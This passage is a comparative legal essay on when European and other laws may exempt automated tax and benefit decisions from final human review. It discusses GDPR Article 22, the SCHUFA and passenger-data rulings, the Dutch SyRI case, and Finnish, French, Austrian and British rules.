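# Human Review of Automated Tax and Benefit Decisions: When Exemptions Are Proportionate

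## What final human review means in tax and benefit administration

Final human review is an official's examination of a case before the decision takes effect, with power to change the outcome. The term became useful once computers could issue tax notices and benefit letters that officials used to write themselves. A fully automated decision is a binding decision on a person's rights or duties that a computer issues without an official examining the case. An exemption from final human review is a legal rule that lets a class of decisions take effect in this way. Lawyers disagree about how far such exemptions may go, and their disagreement is easier to follow with an understanding of where an official could step in during an ordinary case.

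### One income tax assessment, from return to notice

In Finland, an income tax assessment usually starts with a return that the Finnish Tax Administration has filled in, using data from employers, pension institutions and banks, among others. The agency puts this pre-completed return in the taxpayer's online account by the end of March. Its published specimen, *Esitäytetty veroilmoitus 2025* ("pre-completed tax return 2025"), belongs to a fictional Erkki Esimerkki of Tampere. In March 2026 he learns that he owes 413.51 euros in back taxes and that any corrections must arrive by 14 April. If the figures are right, he does nothing, and the calculation stands as his tax decision. The same page states that the agency may decide his case partly or wholly by automated means.

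Suppose Erkki notices that a deduction for his journeys to work is missing and claims it. The agency's computer checks his correction against third-party data and selection rules, which take certain cases out of automatic handling and send them to an official. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle automaattista päätöksentekoa verotus- ja tulliasioissa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), a bill on automated decisions in tax and customs matters, gives examples of such cases, including a deduction above a set amount in euros, records of a different tax that indicate a possible problem, and two pieces of data that contradict each other. In income tax, the agency aims these rules mainly at financially significant sums and at cases where it sees a high risk of error without an official's review.

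If a rule flags Erkki's claim, an official examines it and makes the decision. This is final human review. An official who intends to depart materially from what Erkki reported must first give him a chance to explain. If no rule flags the claim, the computer calculates the tax and issues a new decision without anyone at the agency reading the file.

An official may also handle a case that raised no suspicion. Finnish Customs decides the great majority of its cases by computer, but it assigns some that qualify for automatic handling to its staff, choosing them partly by risk criteria and partly at random. It does this to check the quality of its automation. For an importer whose declaration is selected, the effect is much the same as final human review.

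After the decision, Erkki has to raise any problem himself. Until his assessment's end date, he can add a forgotten deduction or phone the Finnish Tax Administration to have staff correct an obvious arithmetic error. After that, he needs to file a formal claim for adjustment within three years of the start of the following tax year, so by about the end of 2028 for income earned in 2025. This is review on request, in which an official examines a decision only if the person affected notices that something is wrong and asks.

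German income tax law lets officials step in at similar points. *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (2026), from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that the tax office must investigate the facts on its own initiative but may consider experience and cost-effectiveness when deciding how thoroughly to investigate. An office that cannot audit a return may still issue the notice with a "review proviso", which leaves the assessment open to change for as long as the proviso lasts. Businesses usually receive their notices in this form. German law therefore already accepts tax notices that are binding before anyone has audited the case, and it lets an official revisit them without being asked.

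German officials often have less than 20 minutes to check an employee's return, as Kube (2021) noted in *Steuer 4.0*, a lecture on the digital tax office. This brief check, rather than a full inquiry into the taxpayer's affairs, is the realistic alternative to a fully automated decision.

### When a decision counts as fully automated

Computers are involved in nearly every tax notice, so the test for whether a decision is automated is whether an official verifies and approves the outcome. Finland's patent and registration office, PRH, takes this approach. It does not count a decision as automated when its system prepares a draft and an officer checks it, finalises it and makes the decision.

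The formal line between automated and human-reviewed decisions is clear, but in practice a human signature may add very little. Jančát (2025), in *Automation of Processes in Public Administration in Selected Member States*, reports that Austrian courts reject a purely automated decision unless a special law allows it, but accept one that a computer generated and an authorised person cleared for dispatch. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, draws a stricter standard from guidance on European data protection law. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to influence the decision and must consider all the relevant data; someone who accepts the output as a "token gesture" has not intervened. Final human review is worth something only if it meets this second standard, which an official who releases five hundred notices with one keystroke does not.

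An automated system can also do harm without making the final decision. Palmiotto gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefit affair, which led the government to resign in 2021. The risk assessment system did not make the decisions, but thousands of families still fell into debt after the accusations it led to.

A mixed form lies between these two. Finnish law lets an official assess the single point that needs judgement and leaves the rest to the computer. At Finnish Customs, for example, an official may draft a proposed correction and send it to the customer. If the customer agrees or lets the deadline pass, the computer confirms it. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, a comparative study of several legal systems, thinks lawyers should sort decisions into human, automated and hybrid ones because the traditional division between bound and discretionary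 decisions no longer fits. Legislators still use the traditional division, however. Germany's general law on administrative procedure permits a fully automated decision only where the authority has no discretion and no room for assessment.

### Bound decisions, discretion and the program

In a bound decision, the law fixes the outcome once the facts are known. For example, one of the Finnish Tax Administration's penalties for late returns is 3 euros a day, up to 135 euros, so the penalty for a return that is 35 days late is 105 euros whether a person or a computer calculates it.

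A bound decision can still be difficult, however. The Finnish Tax Administration's *Late fee and tax increase in the income taxation of individuals* gives the example of Antti, who claims 6,500 euros for driving to work. The law allows him only the cost of the cheapest means of transport, and a bus season ticket would have cost 1,600 euros. The law leaves no discretion here, but somebody has to find out whether Antti's working hours would have let him take the bus, and banks and employers do not report that sort of fact.

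Discretion is an authority's legal freedom to choose between outcomes in an individual case. The Finnish tax office, for example, may give extra time to pay to someone whose means have temporarily shrunk because of illness, unemployment or another special reason. Two conscientious officials could answer the same request differently and both stay within the law. According to the Finnish Government, the computer handled almost half of these payment arrangements from start to finish in 2019, because the agency had turned its practice into fixed conditions, such as having no tax debts already with the bailiffs. Officials in such a system still exercise discretion, but they do so once, for everybody, when they write the conditions, which Ferrari Zumbini calls an "anticipation of discretion".

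A rule-based program applies conditions that people wrote in advance. Finnish Customs uses only such programs and excludes AI that learns, and the Finnish Tax Administration says its automation follows precise, pre-defined rules. In a learned model, a computer has derived the conditions statistically from data. Jančát notes that Slovakia's tax authorities use such a model to estimate the risk of VAT fraud.

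The difference between rule-based programs and learned models matters most when somebody complains. With a rule-based program, an official can, at least in principle, find the condition that produced the outcome and compare it with the statute. A learned model relies on patterns in past cases, which may be accurate on average but still give the taxpayer no legally recognisable reason for the decision. An agency can also combine the two, using a learned model to choose which returns an official should see and a rule-based program to decide the others. Neither type is inherently safe. A rule that misstates the law is easy to read, but the computer will still apply it to every case that meets its conditions.

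### Why these agencies work in bulk

Tax agencies decide very many similar cases by fixed formulas, mostly on data that others supply. German lawyers call this mass administration, and Kube gives it as one reason tax offices adopted computers early. Finland's tax office makes more than 16 million decisions a year, and the Finnish Government describes most of them as calculation or inference from undisputed income data, statutory tax scales and other clear facts.

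Some benefits are also decided automatically. The Finnish pension insurer Veritas issues automated decisions on earnings-related pensions when a case needs no individual consideration, and Austrian authorities, according to Jančát, automatically award study grants based on the application alone. Automation suits benefits that depend on an earnings record or a certificate of enrolment much better than those that depend on whether two people share a household or how far someone can walk.

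Legislators have also changed the law to make it easier to process decisions in bulk. In several reforms from 2016 on, Finland rewrote its tax penalties so that a statutory formula sets the amount and the tax agency generally need not consider whether the taxpayer was at fault. In 2021 the agency charged nearly 300,000 late fees, almost all by computer. A decision may therefore involve no discretion because parliament removed it. Whether parliament was right to do so is a separate question from whether a computer may apply the remaining rules.

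Data from third parties make automated tax assessment possible, but they also introduce errors that the taxpayer did not make. A German tax office should normally hear the taxpayer before it departs significantly from a return to the taxpayer's disadvantage. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages note an exception when the office replaces the taxpayer's figure with one submitted electronically by a body with a statutory reporting duty. If an employer reports the wrong wage, the mistake can therefore enter the tax notice without the taxpayer being heard first.

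The Finnish Government goes further and argues that handling such matters case by case would not make decisions more correct or protect taxpayers better. The Government is defending its own bill, and its argument depends on the quality of the data and selection rules behind it.

### The question, and two cases

The Finnish tax office built up its automated procedure in stages from 2005. In November 2019, the deputy parliamentary ombudsman found the procedure unlawful because it had no basis in a sufficiently precise statute that took account of good administration, legal protection and the liability of officials. General legislation followed in May 2023. Legislators as well as agencies therefore face the question of whether the law may exempt some classes of decision from final human review while keeping it for others, and on what grounds.

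An exemption from human review can be based on the decision involving no discretion, the sum being small, the person getting what they asked for, or an official being available afterwards on request. A legislature can also group decisions into risk tiers by how likely and how serious a wrong outcome is, with separate safeguards for each tier. It matters a great deal whether a decision is adverse, meaning that it refuses, reduces, reclaims or penalises. Finnish Customs almost exclusively automates decisions that grant the customer's claim, and it leaves sanctions to officials. The Finnish tax office, under the same general statute, automates hundreds of thousands of penalties.

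Two simple cases help to test the grounds. In the first, a computer registers that a tax return arrived after the deadline and charges a late-filing fee of 100 euros. Real fees are similar. The Finnish Tax Administration charges individuals 50 euros and partnerships 100, usually without contacting them first. It waives the fee if the taxpayer had a valid reason for filing late, but a computer that has only the date of arrival cannot detect that the taxpayer was in hospital.

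In the other case, a computer stops a benefit of 800 euros a month because an income register shows wages above the limit. The recipient may have earned those wages in that period, or they may be back pay for an earlier one, or the employer may have entered them under the wrong person. After three months, the recipient is 2,400 euros short and three rent payments have come due.

Charging a 100-euro fee and withholding a benefit are both adverse decisions. Both could also be bound decisions that a rule-based program takes on recorded data, so a test of discretion alone does not distinguish them. They differ in the size of the loss, how fast it grows, and whether later repayment can make up for it. Refunding a wrongly charged fee more or less repairs the loss, but paying benefit arrears does not undo an eviction.

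The main fear among supporters of exemptions is that a duty to review every decision would bring the agency to a halt. The Finnish Government argued that, without automation, its tax office would have to hire a disproportionate number of staff to meet the statutory deadlines. Supporters also fear that officials would spend their days approving undisputed sums while cases that need thought wait.

Opponents fear most that a single wrong rule will produce the same wrong decision thousands of times before anyone in the agency notices, and that many of those affected will be unable to object. They also fear losing the only participant who can consider circumstances the form doesn't cover. Ferrari Zumbini finds the same worry in Spain, where leading scholars think the constitution may forbid a measure as arbitrary if no human fully supervises the computer and the measure leaves out factors an official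 would have weighed.

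## The legal sources of a duty of human review

The Spanish scholars base their worry on Spain's constitution. A person in any EU country who objects to a fully automated decision could also turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 is the closest European law comes to a general duty of human review, although its exceptions leave governments a lot of discretion.

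### Article 22 and the exception for national law

Under Article 22, people have a right not to face decisions that rest "solely" on a computer's processing, where these have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example. There is no minimum sum, so a late-filing fee of 100 euros presumably counts just as the loss of an 800-euro benefit does, because it creates a debt where there was none. Only human beings have this right, so a company that receives an automated penalty has to look for protection elsewhere.

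For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits such decisions or merely lets people object to them. Up to half the member states did not regard it as a prohibition. The difference matters in mass administration because many people who receive a tax notice never ask how the office produced it, and a right that depends on objecting would not protect them. In guidelines first adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities favoured reading Article 22 as a prohibition because that protects people without their having to act. The Court of Justice of the EU agreed in December 2023, in its judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and applies without anyone having to invoke it.

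The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises full automation. A tax office has no contract with the people it assesses, and their consent means little when the office can levy penalties, so in practice it needs an authorising law. That law must lay down "suitable measures" to safeguard the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.

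Article 22 does not specify how explicit the authorisation must be, and the Nordic countries differ widely. Sweden's Administration Act has a single clause, in force since July 2018, allowing one official, several officials jointly or an automated procedure to make a decision. The clause authorises automation clearly enough, but any safeguards have to come from the rest of Swedish law. Denmark's statute on student grants provides for electronic applications and electronic decisions but does not state that a computer will make the decisions. Finland's 2023 legislation sets out conditions in some detail. The Finnish Government's *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lagstiftning om automatiserat beslutsfattande* (2022), the Swedish-language text of its tax and customs bill, describes that legislation as an exception to the EU prohibition.

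A suitable measure is harder to define. For contracts and consent, Article 22 requires at least that the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. It has no such list for decisions that a law authorises. In the SCHUFA judgment, however, the Court stated that suitable measures in national law include at least those same rights, along with sound statistical methods and steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. This makes it difficult for a government to argue that it may choose other safeguards instead, such as regular audits of the program. The statement was something of an aside, since the Court left a German court to judge the German statute in question, and the case did not concern tax. But the wording is general. If it applies to tax and benefits, a legislature may drop final human review but has to keep review on request.

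A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who cannot find out how the computer reached it. In February 2025, the Court held in case C-203/22 that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to Rijo, an organisation that claims trade secrecy must submit that claim to the competent authority or a court rather than simply refuse to answer.

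Article 22 further restricts fully automated decisions based on health data and other sensitive data, allowing them only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. This affects benefit agencies more than tax authorities, because an agency can hardly decide a disability claim without health data, while most people's income tax can be calculated without any sensitive data.

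### When a score is already a decision

The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) began when a lender refused a loan to someone with a poor credit score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA answered only in general terms and argued that it merely supplied a number, while the lender made the decision. The Court disagreed, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender cannot explain the score and the agency, which can, would have no duty to do so.

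The same reasoning could apply inside a single public authority. Suppose a benefit agency's learned model rates a claim as probably fraudulent and an official then refuses it. If officials almost always follow the rating, SCHUFA suggests that the rating was already the decision, even though an official formally refused the claim. The agency would then need a law authorising the automated decision. A rule that only selects a tax return for an official to examine is less likely to count as a decision, since the official must still assess the facts and may well accept the return. The obvious evidence would be how often officials depart from the rating, but the Court set no percentage. National constitutional law may also apply to risk scores that lead to no decision at all. Jančát describes a 2021 ruling in which Slovakia's Constitutional Court objected to the tax authorities' scoring of businesses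 without a legal basis.

### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The existing text gives people the right not to be subject to automated decisions, then lists three exceptions. The Commission's version said that an organisation may base a decision solely on automated processing if one of those same three grounds applies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The Commission also wanted to let companies treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made the same decision.

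The member states soon dropped the new structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text from the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, because the text appeared to have dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft dated 21 May, also returned to the "right not to be subject" wording. In June, two European Parliament committees published a joint draft report. It largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

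The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a first attempt failed. Four days later, Parliament still had no position (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The proposal had drawn more than 1,000 amendments there. Negotiations cannot start until Parliament has a position, and the existing Article 22 applies until they finish.

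Whether the rule is written as a prohibition with exceptions or a permission with conditions matters less to tax and benefit offices than the debate might suggest. The Commission's proposal and the Council's May draft both keep the exception for decisions that national law authorises, and both still require suitable measures. The looser test for contracts would help lenders and insurers, but not an agency acting under a statute. The choice of structure might still affect doubtful cases, because courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and would have less reason to read the conditions of a permission that way. Britain is no longer bound by the EU text, and since February 2026 its law has permitted most significant automated decisions subject to safeguards.

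### France and Austria: control over the program

Few countries have filled in the details themselves. *Draft Comparative Study on Administrative Law and the Use of AI* (Wolswinkel, 2022) surveyed 24 members of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, and found little administrative legislation specifically about automated decisions. Courts fell back on general principles, which in several countries come from the constitution.

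In 2018 a group of French senators asked the Constitutional Council, which can review statutes before they take effect, to strike down a provision that allowed agencies to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. The senators feared that agencies would give up their powers to programs that rewrite their own rules. In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the Council upheld the provision because of its conditions. The agency must state in the decision that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the main features of how it worked. The person must be able to appeal within the administration, which may not rely on the algorithm alone to decide the appeal. The person can then appeal to a judge, who can order the agency to disclose the algorithm's characteristics. These decisions may not use sensitive data, including health data, which makes French law stricter on this point than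 Article 22 of the GDPR.

The Council also held that the agency must control the program and any changes to it well enough to explain to each person, in detail and in intelligible form, how the program handled their case. The agency therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025), in *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary*, note that lawyers can read this emphasis on human control as quite restrictive. The ban is aimed at systems that keep changing after the agency starts using them, and its terms do not cover a learned model that the agency has tested and then frozen. Such a model would probably still breach the duty to explain, unless the agency could show in detail why it refused a particular claim.

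French law requires the agency to understand and control the program before using it to make decisions, but an official must review a case only if the person appeals.

Austrian courts reached a similar conclusion three decades earlier. In 1987, the Constitutional Court reasoned that the law attributes every administrative decision to a particular authority, which answers for it. That authority must therefore actually be able to decisively influence the computer-supported process behind the decision. For this reason, Austria requires a special law or, failing that, a person who clears the decision for dispatch. Jančát lists decisions on late tax payments and the annual adjustment of income tax among the automated decisions that a special law permits.

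Austrian law also sets strict requirements for the reasons an authority gives. The Supreme Administrative Court held in 1985 that an authority cannot excuse a poor statement of reasons by citing its computer system's limited capacity. Authorities therefore cannot use black-box AI systems, whose workings nobody can explain, in administrative decisions. However, an authority may leave out reasons when it grants a person's request.

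Austria also allows the authority to fine a driver without hearing him first when a camera has recorded a traffic offence. If the driver objects in time, even without giving reasons, the fine lapses and the ordinary procedure continues. In Jančát's account, this right to object makes the missing hearing proportionate. Objecting is much easier for the driver than an appeal in which he must show what the authority got wrong, though he still has to open the letter and meet the deadline.

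### Finland: good administration and personal liability

In 2019 the Finnish deputy ombudsman found the tax office's automated procedure unlawful, relying on the constitution's provisions on the rule of law, good administration, taxation and the accountability of officials. The procedure lacked a statutory basis, and she also criticised the quality of ordinary casework. The tax office did not give adequate reasons for its decisions. It also asked people who had filed electronic returns for further information, but she could not establish how the automated decisions that followed had taken their answers into account. Taxpayers in that position have technically been heard, but they cannot know whether their answers made any difference.

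Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution, had encountered the same problem when several ministries put their own clauses on automated decisions into bills. In four opinions in 2018 and 2019, the committee found that automation raised questions that Finland's general administrative statutes did not cover. According to the Finnish Government, the committee asked for general legislation without delay and for no more separate proposals for single branches of the administration in the meantime.

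One of these questions was personal liability, which is unusually important in Finland. Under section 118 of the constitution, officials are responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts, and anyone whose rights an official has violated can demand the official's punishment as well as damages. If a computer unlawfully refuses a deduction, no official has acted in that case. The fault might lie with the programmer, the lawyer who approved the rule or the manager who put it into use. It might also lie with nobody in particular, in which case the taxpayer would lose a constitutional remedy merely because the agency changed its working methods.

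The 2023 legislation responds by attaching liability to the system. It sets out how official liability applies when a computer decides, and it requires agencies to document how they develop their automated procedures and to control their quality. An agency may automate a case if nothing in it needs individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the points that do. An individual must be able to ask the same agency to reconsider the decision free of charge, unless the computer granted what the person asked for. This last requirement does not cover companies. Mäntylä and colleagues add that only rule-based programs qualify, so a Finnish agency cannot leave the final decision to a machine-learning model even where the law fixes the outcome.

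The general statute does not let a computer decide a request for reconsideration. However, the Finnish Government's tax and customs bill proposed allowing this in certain situations, citing the bulk nature of the work. If the SCHUFA minimum applies to tax, the taxpayer must still be able to reach an official in those situations.

### The passenger-data ruling: an official for every match

EU law does require an official to examine every adverse result in one field, the screening of air passengers. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send their booking data to a special unit in each member state. The unit's computers compare the data with police databases and with criteria set in advance, to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An official must review each positive match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it to an authority that could act on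 it. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. The Court of Justice upheld the directive in June 2022 (case C-817/19), but only by interpreting it strictly.

The error rate helps explain why the Court took the review so seriously. In 2018 and 2019, officials who checked the matches by hand found that the computers had wrongly flagged at least five out of every six people they identified. The Court required member states to give reviewing officials clear and precise criteria for judging whether a match really pointed to a person involved in serious crime and whether it was discriminatory. It also excluded self-learning systems that change their assessment criteria without human intervention, reasoning that individual review may lose its value if an official cannot find out why the program flagged a passenger.

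Computers clear nearly all passengers, and officials do not review those results. Even under this strict regime, the law therefore exempts most results from human review and reserves it for those that could harm someone.

There are good reasons for caution in applying the ruling to tax and benefits. The directive already required individual review, a false match can expose an innocent traveller to the police, and the screening criteria produce suspicions, whereas a tax office usually has recorded facts. A tax calculated from undisputed wages has little in common with such screening, but a stopped benefit is a closer parallel. When a computer compares a claimant's file with an income register and finds wages above the limit, it has also produced a match, which may be wrong for ordinary reasons such as back pay. If five in six of these matches were wrong, an agency could hardly defend stopping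 payments before anyone had checked, though the ruling would be a much weaker argument for review if the error rate were one in a thousand.

### British tax notices and the missing officer

In Britain the dispute was over the word "officer". The Taxes Management Act 1970 allows "an officer" of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, to require someone to file a return, and an authorised officer to determine certain penalties. HMRC had long left both tasks largely to its computers. The usual first penalty for a late personal return is 100 pounds, so the cases concerned almost exactly the small late-filing fee that seems easiest to automate.

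In *Khan Properties* (2017), the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, set aside a company's late-filing penalty because the statute required an officer to determine the penalty and only a computer had done so. Two individuals, Rogers and Shaw, then won on the related ground that HMRC had not shown that an officer gave them notice to file. The Upper Tribunal reversed those two decisions in December 2019, holding that a notice need not identify an officer. By then the Government had announced that it would legislate.

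Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 provides that HMRC may do anything that tax legislation empowers an officer to do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". Parliament made the section apply as if it had always been in force, except for taxpayers who had won before 11 March 2020 on the ground that an officer had not acted, and whose win still stood.

The argument about the officer did not depend on whether the returns had been late or the penalties too high, and section 103 did not address those questions. It left existing rights of appeal in place and added no new safeguard. It is about as complete a legal basis as one could want, but it would not have satisfied the Finnish committee, which also wanted legislation to cover good administration and liability. Czech law still has an obstacle similar to the British one. Its code of administrative procedure provides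 that authorised officials carry out an authority's acts, which Jančát treats as a fundamental limit on automation.

### A legal basis, a responsible human and a look at each case

People who call for a "human in the loop" may want any of three things: a statute that permits the automation, a person who is accountable for it, or an official who reviews the individual case. An agency can provide one of these without the others.

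Requiring a legal basis prevents an agency from automating its work by internal instruction and makes parliament debate which decisions to include. It does not help someone who receives a wrong notice. The Finnish ombudsman's remedy was legislation, and computers have continued to assess tax under it, so her decision was not a ruling against automated tax assessment itself, though it can be misread as one.

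Whether a responsible human must also look at each case is more contested. Wolswinkel reports an argument from the academic literature that full automation amounts to delegating an authority's power to a machine, because the authority no longer has meaningful oversight. On this view, the authority acts lawfully only if officials can show that they genuinely reviewed the decision, which in effect requires case-by-case review. The Finnish legislation instead assumes that an authority can control its decisions by controlling the rules. The Finnish view seems better when the decision is bound and the program is rule-based. Whoever approves the rule that a late return costs 100 euros has far more influence on the outcome than a clerk who releases the finished notices. The view is less convincing when the outcome depends on something that whoever wrote the rule did not foresee, such as an employer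 entering wages under the wrong person.

Somebody has to look at the file, or at least hear from the claimant, to catch a mistake of that sort. Even an official who looks may miss it because, as Wolswinkel points out, people tend to trust a computer's output and to scrutinise it less than a colleague's work. A general duty of oversight does not guarantee that anyone looks at a particular file. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, but a person can oversee a system without examining every case.

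Most of these sources do little to distinguish the late-filing fee from the stopped benefit. Both have legal effects under Article 22, a statute can authorise both, and an official can be answerable for the program behind either. The passenger-data ruling comes closest to distinguishing them, because the Court considered how often the computer was wrong and what a wrong match could do to the person concerned.

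## How a proportionality test judges an exemption

In the passenger-data case, the Court of Justice considered error rates and harm as part of a proportionality test, which courts across Europe use when a state limits a right. The wording varies, but a government normally has to show that the limit has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim, helps to achieve that aim, goes no further than necessary, and does not burden people out of proportion to the public benefit. A measure that fails any one of these requirements is unlawful. *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025) traces the principle to both EU and national public law.

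### The safeguard that an exemption removes

A court reviewing an exemption judges the rule that lets an automated decision take effect before an official has looked at the case. Under that rule, the person loses whatever the official's review would have provided. The court does not decide whether a 100-euro penalty for a late return is too high, or whether a benefit should end once wages pass a limit. Those questions concern tax and benefit law, and the answers would be the same if an official had made every decision.

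A taxpayer who filed late because he was in hospital loses a hearing, the chance to explain before the agency charges the fee. A benefit claimant may not get proper reasons, since "income above the limit" is little help to someone who cannot see which employer reported the income. Privacy is at stake because automation depends on linking registers. Equality is at stake because a program may treat people in different circumstances alike, and a selection rule may pick out one group more often than others. The right to an effective remedy depends on how soon someone with the power to correct a mistake hears about it. Stopping a benefit can also threaten a claimant's subsistence. Langford (2020) points out in *Taming the Digital Leviathan* that a UN covenant recognises everyone's right to social security, though the United States has not ratified the covenant.

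Final human review helps protect these rights but is not itself one of them, so a government can defend an exemption by showing that something else protects the rights well enough.

### The evidence a government needs

The text of the law is the evidence for whether an exemption has a legal basis. The European Convention on Human Rights requires that people be able to find the rule and foresee how it will affect them, but it does not require an act of parliament. For an exemption, a claimant should be able to work out from published rules whether a computer may decide the case, and on what facts.

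Governments can usually name a legitimate aim, such as prompt decisions, equal treatment or careful use of public money. The wording of the aim matters because it determines which alternatives a court will later compare. If the aim is to spend as little as possible on administration, full automation will count as necessary, because no arrangement that involves an official costs as little. Several arrangements might achieve a different aim, such as deciding millions of cases correctly and on time.

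To show that an exemption is suitable, an agency needs figures on how the exemption has changed processing times and on what the officials it freed are doing now. The argument that automation leaves more time for difficult cases fails if the agency has abolished those officials' posts. At this stage, courts normally require only that a measure contribute something to its aim.

The final balancing step requires the most detailed evidence. A court needs to know how many decisions in the exempt class are wrong, how much the people affected lose, how long they wait for a correction and how many never get one. An agency-wide error rate does not provide this information, because it gives a wrong late fee the same weight as a wrongly stopped benefit.

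A legislature that used risk categories to decide exemptions would still need to find out how decisions within each category turn out. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and Kastanas and Pavlidis noticed that its rules adjust for actual use in only one direction. A system on the high-risk list can escape the strict duties if its actual use poses little danger, but an unlisted system does not automatically acquire those duties when its use has severe consequences. A risk tier in a tax or benefit statute could have the same defect.

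### Milder alternatives

An exemption is necessary only if no milder arrangement would serve the aim about as well. The obvious alternative, hiring more staff, would preserve final human review in full, but the Finnish Government rejected it because the number of new officials would be disproportionate. This argument is reasonable if the government gives the number. Courts seldom order a state to spend without limit, but they do not have to accept an unsupported claim that review is unaffordable.

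Partial automation, which Finnish law already allows, costs less. In a benefit case, an official might decide only whether the wages in the register belong to the month in question.

The legislature could also keep final human review for adverse decisions only. An agency might, for example, issue a million decisions a year, 50,000 of them adverse. If a check takes 20 minutes and an official works 1,600 hours a year, checking every decision would take about 208 officials, and checking only the adverse ones about 10. Such an agency would struggle to show that it needs to exempt adverse decisions as well. The argument is weaker in tax. At the same rate, checking Finland's nearly 300,000 late fees in 2021 would take about 60 officials, even though the statute fixes the amount of these penalties.

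Spot checks are the cheapest option. An official who examines a random sample may discover a badly written rule before it affects everyone, but the checks don't directly help claimants whose files aren't in the sample. They are better than no review, but a government can't present them as a substitute for a hearing.

A legislature might also let the computer decide but postpone the harm. The agency would announce that it intends to stop the benefit, keep paying for a few weeks, and have an official examine the case if the claimant replies. The agency would pay some people who turn out not to qualify, but officials would only have to examine disputed cases.

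### SyRI: a balance the court could not check

Dutch judges worked through most of these steps in a February 2020 case about Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), a system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. According to The Hague District Court (2020), SyRI linked files held by municipalities, the tax administration and other public bodies, and could draw on 17 categories of data. A secret risk model gave points for indicators of possible fraud, and people whose score reached a set threshold became potential hits. Analysts at the social affairs inspectorate then checked these hits, removed false ones and produced risk reports on the people they considered worth investigating.

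The court found that a SyRI risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even though SyRI did not stop anyone's benefit. The report could stay on a register for two years, the police and prosecutors could ask for it, and nobody had a duty to tell the person it existed.

Several civil society groups and a trade union argued that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention. Both sides accepted that the system interfered with that right and that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The court accepted that there was a pressing need for action, relying on uncontested figures that included 153 million euros of social security fraud.

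The court was lenient about whether SyRI worked. The groups said that the projects had produced no results, but the court said the State did not have to establish the system's effectiveness in advance. It also rejected the groups' proposal to check people more strictly when they first applied, because the groups had not produced enough facts to show that such checks would remove the need for SyRI. People who challenge an exemption could easily face the same difficulty, since the agency usually holds the data that would show whether an alternative would work.

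The legislation failed because it did not strike a fair balance between fraud control and privacy. The State had refused to disclose the risk model even to the court, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour, so the judges could not check whether the indicators were valid or discriminatory. They had reason to worry about discrimination, because the State had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and a model with access to so much data might pick people out for being poor or having an immigrant background. They also objected that the law excluded hardly any kind of personal data and that no independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed all the data it used.

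The court ruled against the system even though analysts checked its results for false hits. It considered this check insufficient because the way the analysts made the final selection was also secret. A human check carries little weight in a proportionality test if nobody outside the agency can find out what it involves.

The court did not rule on whether the legislation was clear enough to serve as a legal basis, whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22, or whether SyRI infringed the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. The government did not appeal, and SyRI came to an end. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), the ruling has few formal consequences for other systems, and a more transparent one might survive a challenge. The court did not object to risk profiles as such.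 It noted that Dutch courts had accepted them in earlier cases where agencies exchanged a limited set of data and used objective criteria.

The late-filing fee would do much better on transparency. The statute sets the deadline and the amount, the computer uses one date, and the taxpayer can check all three. A decision to stop a benefit based on an income register falls somewhere in between, depending on whether the letter lists the wages the agency counted.

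### Goldberg and Mathews: what happens during the wait

American courts ask a similar question without dividing it into steps. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's property without due process of law, and property here includes benefits that a statute entitles them to.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City residents whose welfare the city had stopped or was about to stop. Officials were already heavily involved in these decisions. A caseworker discussed any doubts about eligibility with the recipient, a supervisor had to agree, and a more senior official reviewed the file if the recipient asked within seven days. The recipient could write to that official but not appear in person, and a full hearing took place only after payments had ended. The Court ruled that the city must hold a hearing before stopping payments. At that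 hearing, the recipient had to be able to speak, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer, and an impartial official had to give reasons for the decision.

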